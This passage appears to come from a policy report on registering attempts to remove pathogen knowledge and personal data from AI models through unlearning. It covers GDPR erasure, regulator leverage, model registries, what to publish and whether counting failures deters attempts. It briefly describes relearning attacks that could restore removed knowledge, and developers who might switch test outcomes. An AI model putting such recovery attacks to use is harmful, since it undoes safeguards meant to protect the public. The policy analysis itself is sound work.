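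The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. But the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

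Audit quality is another problem, because each company chooses its own auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, calls for rules on who does audits and argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern applies to removal claims, since an auditor that insisted on seeing every failed run could lose the job to one that didn't.

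### Requests to erase personal data

Under the GDPR, a company that receives an erasure request normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can take two more for a difficult case. If it doesn't act on the request, it must explain why. A person should therefore find out if every attempt to remove their data failed, but the company doesn't have to disclose failed attempts that came before a successful one.

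Data protection authorities can order a company to hand over any information they need for their work, which could include its run logs. But like the AI Office, they have to know what to ask for. An authority could solve this by telling companies in advance that it will accept unlearning as erasure only if they registered their attempts.

### Refusing to count unregistered evidence

Anyone whose acceptance matters to developers could require registration by refusing to count unregistered successes. Medical journals took this approach when they refused to publish unregistered trials. It could give developers a reason to register because they want other people to believe their removal claims, much as researchers want to be published.

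The AI Office is well placed to require registration. The code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the margin must allow for uncertainty about whether their mitigations work. The office could decide that an unregistered removal is too uncertain to rely on. The developer would then have to treat the model as if it still contained the pathogen knowledge and protect it with other safeguards. The European Food Safety Authority similarly treats applications based on unnotified studies as invalid.

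Others could use the same lever:

- **Evaluators** could refuse to certify a model unless they can see the registered attempts. A developer could hire a less demanding firm, so this works only if most evaluators adopt the rule.
- **Large customers**, such as hospitals and government agencies, could put registration in their contracts.
- **Conferences** could require it for papers on unlearning, though companies can announce a removal without publishing a paper.
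- **Courts** could give less weight to an unregistered claim. In a US copyright case, the newspaper or novelist suing the developer can usually demand relevant internal records, including those of failed attempts.

Journal editors often broke their own rule on registration, so a body that doesn't benefit from accepting the evidence should be the one to require it. An evaluator that wants repeat business may be too lenient, but a regulator doesn't have that incentive.

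A regulator's refusal to accept unregistered results should apply only to successes. If a developer reports an unregistered failure, the regulator should still take it seriously, because few developers would invent one.

### The 2024 proposal to register models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep databases of the most advanced AI models. Developers would register each model before its public release and check or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power and general design, and the results of any evaluations the developer had run. Governments would keep sensitive information confidential and fine noncompliant developers a percentage of their turnover. Businesses would have to verify that the models they use are registered, which is close to the journals' approach.

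Unlike a registry of removal attempts, a model registry would list only the one model the developer released in the example and omit the 11 failures. Its entries would also appear after the developer had seen the test results, so they couldn't show whether the developer had switched outcomes.

The third difference concerns related models. To reduce paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain entries for only the most capable model on each important measure. An unlearned model is meant to be less capable than the original in one area, so the registry might hold an up-to-date entry for the original and none for the version without the pathogen knowledge.

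Much of the proposal would still be useful. With a model registry in place, a government agency would already know the developer and the starting model, have a secure database and be able to impose fines. It could then add a list of removal attempts to each model's entry. But the proposal aims to collect information that developers already have, with little extra work, while registering attempts would require them to write down a plan they might otherwise never have made.

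### What a public entry would give away

Publishing every entry could help people misuse a model. If a developer registers 12 failed attempts to remove pathogen knowledge and releases the model anyway, anyone can see that the knowledge is probably still there. A criminal might have guessed that already, and can test a model directly if its weights are public. Still, a searchable list of failures from many developers would save criminals from having to test dozens of models.

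The description of the attack is more dangerous. If an entry showed that 200 documents and three passes of training might be enough to restore the knowledge, an attacker would know how much work to expect. Researchers already publish such details for open models, but those experiments use multiple-choice questions and invented authors more often than complete instructions for making a weapon. A registry could keep the attack and the forget set confidential while publishing the pass mark and the score.

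Rivals would be more interested in the method and its settings. A developer might have spent months on hundreds of pilot runs to find settings that work, and a competitor could copy those settings from the registry within minutes.

Publishing the fingerprint of a document that contains personal data can expose who asked for its removal. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the document, but anyone who has a copy can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. If someone asks a developer to remove a newspaper story about their arrest, a public fingerprint could confirm that they made the request. The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret string to the document before computing the fingerprint.

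### Three ways to publish

The registry could publish each entry in full, keep entries confidential and publish a count of attempts, or publish the full entries after a delay.

| Design | Can outsiders check the number of attempts? | Can they check for switched outcomes? | Can they judge the quality of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential entry, public count | Yes | No | No |
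| Delayed release | Only after the delay, unless the registry also publishes a count | After the delay | After the delay |

In all three designs, the count is only as complete as the registry.

Publishing the number of attempts would help outsiders judge a reported success without revealing anything about the method. If they know that the developer made 12 attempts and one passed, they can apply the Bonferroni correction and ask whether the successful model would have passed a test with a false-pass rate of about 0.4%.

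Readers can't tell from a published count of attempts whether the developer replaced a relearning attack with a multiple-choice test. To catch such a switch, the registry's staff could compare each public claim with the confidential entry and publish a short statement, such as "12 attempts, one pass, registered primary outcome reported". The test could stay confidential, but outsiders would have to trust the staff.

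Delaying publication works well for protecting trade secrets, because settings that give a company an advantage today may be worthless in two years, but readers who have to decide now whether to trust a model need the information sooner. Drug sponsors can sometimes postpone reporting their results for almost three years after a trial's data are complete, and many AI models would be obsolete by then. Delay also doesn't make dangerous information safe. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers before publishing the entry, but if the model's weights are public, people keep their copies.

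A fourth possibility is to show different readers different parts of an entry. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers give only governments the details of how they build their models. Developers would share information about risks and mitigations with governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive this information only if it also contributed some. This would give developers a reason to report their failures, since they could then learn from those of others.

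Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, and knowledge removal is an example. Their scheme puts data filtering among the development details reported only to governments, but puts safeguards against misuse, which could include unlearning, in the category also shared with other developers. Those developers might therefore hear about a failed unlearning attempt but not about a failed attempt to filter out the same material.

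For removal claims, the best compromise is probably to keep the entry confidential but publish the count and the staff's statement whenever the developer claims a success. If the developer makes no claim, there is nothing misleading to correct, and publishing the failures would mainly help attackers. The regulator would still see the failures, and other developers could too under an arrangement like the one Kolt and colleagues describe.

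The registry's rules should be public even if its entries are not, because outsiders need to know what developers must register and what counts as a pass. In September 2026, a group of advocates objected to a US government process for reviewing advanced models before release because the administration had not published the framework behind it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it.

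### Would counting failures discourage developers from trying?

A developer that fails in 11 of 12 unlearning attempts has a worse-looking record than one that never tries. If customers or regulators hold the failures against it, the developer may decide not to attempt removal, leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, V the value of a success to the developer, c the cost of the attempt and f the damage from a recorded failure. The attempt is worth making if:

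pV > c + (1 − p)f

Suppose a success is worth $1 million and an attempt costs $10,000. If the method has a 50% chance of working, the developer will try it unless a recorded failure costs more than $980,000. If the chance is 5%, a cost above about $42,000 is enough to deter them. The objection is therefore most serious for unusual methods that will probably fail, some of which may be the ones the field most needs tested.

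Research on drug companies shows that disclosed failures change what other firms do. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) found that companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects after news that a competitor had abandoned a drug for the same market that used the same technology, even though they would face less competition. They seem to have treated the failure as evidence that their own drug wouldn't work either.

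Abandoning these drugs can save companies from spending years on a bad idea, but some of the drugs might have worked. Krieger studied the firms that heard about the failures, not whether having to disclose failures made firms less willing to start projects. We therefore can't use his results to predict how a developer would react to having its own failures counted.

Even the effect on rivals may be weaker in unlearning. A drug company that stops a project can save many millions of dollars, while a developer can often test a rival's failed method on its own model for very little money. Results also vary so much between models that a method's failure on one may reveal little about how it would work on another. Data filtering is closer to drug development, because each full-scale attempt requires an expensive training run. Developers who learned that a rival's filter had failed could easily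 decide not to try something similar.

A model registry can reduce the discouragement by also showing which developers never attempted removal. If it listed every advanced model with its score on the pathogen questions, a developer that had made no attempt would appear with an unmodified model that scored 64%, which looks worse than 11 failures followed by a success. Regulators could also promise not to penalise properly reported failures, which would lower f directly.

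Pilots need the most protection because developers use them to try unlikely ideas. If developers register pilots in batches and the public count includes only full-scale runs, a strange method that fails on a small model will do almost no harm to its inventors' reputations.
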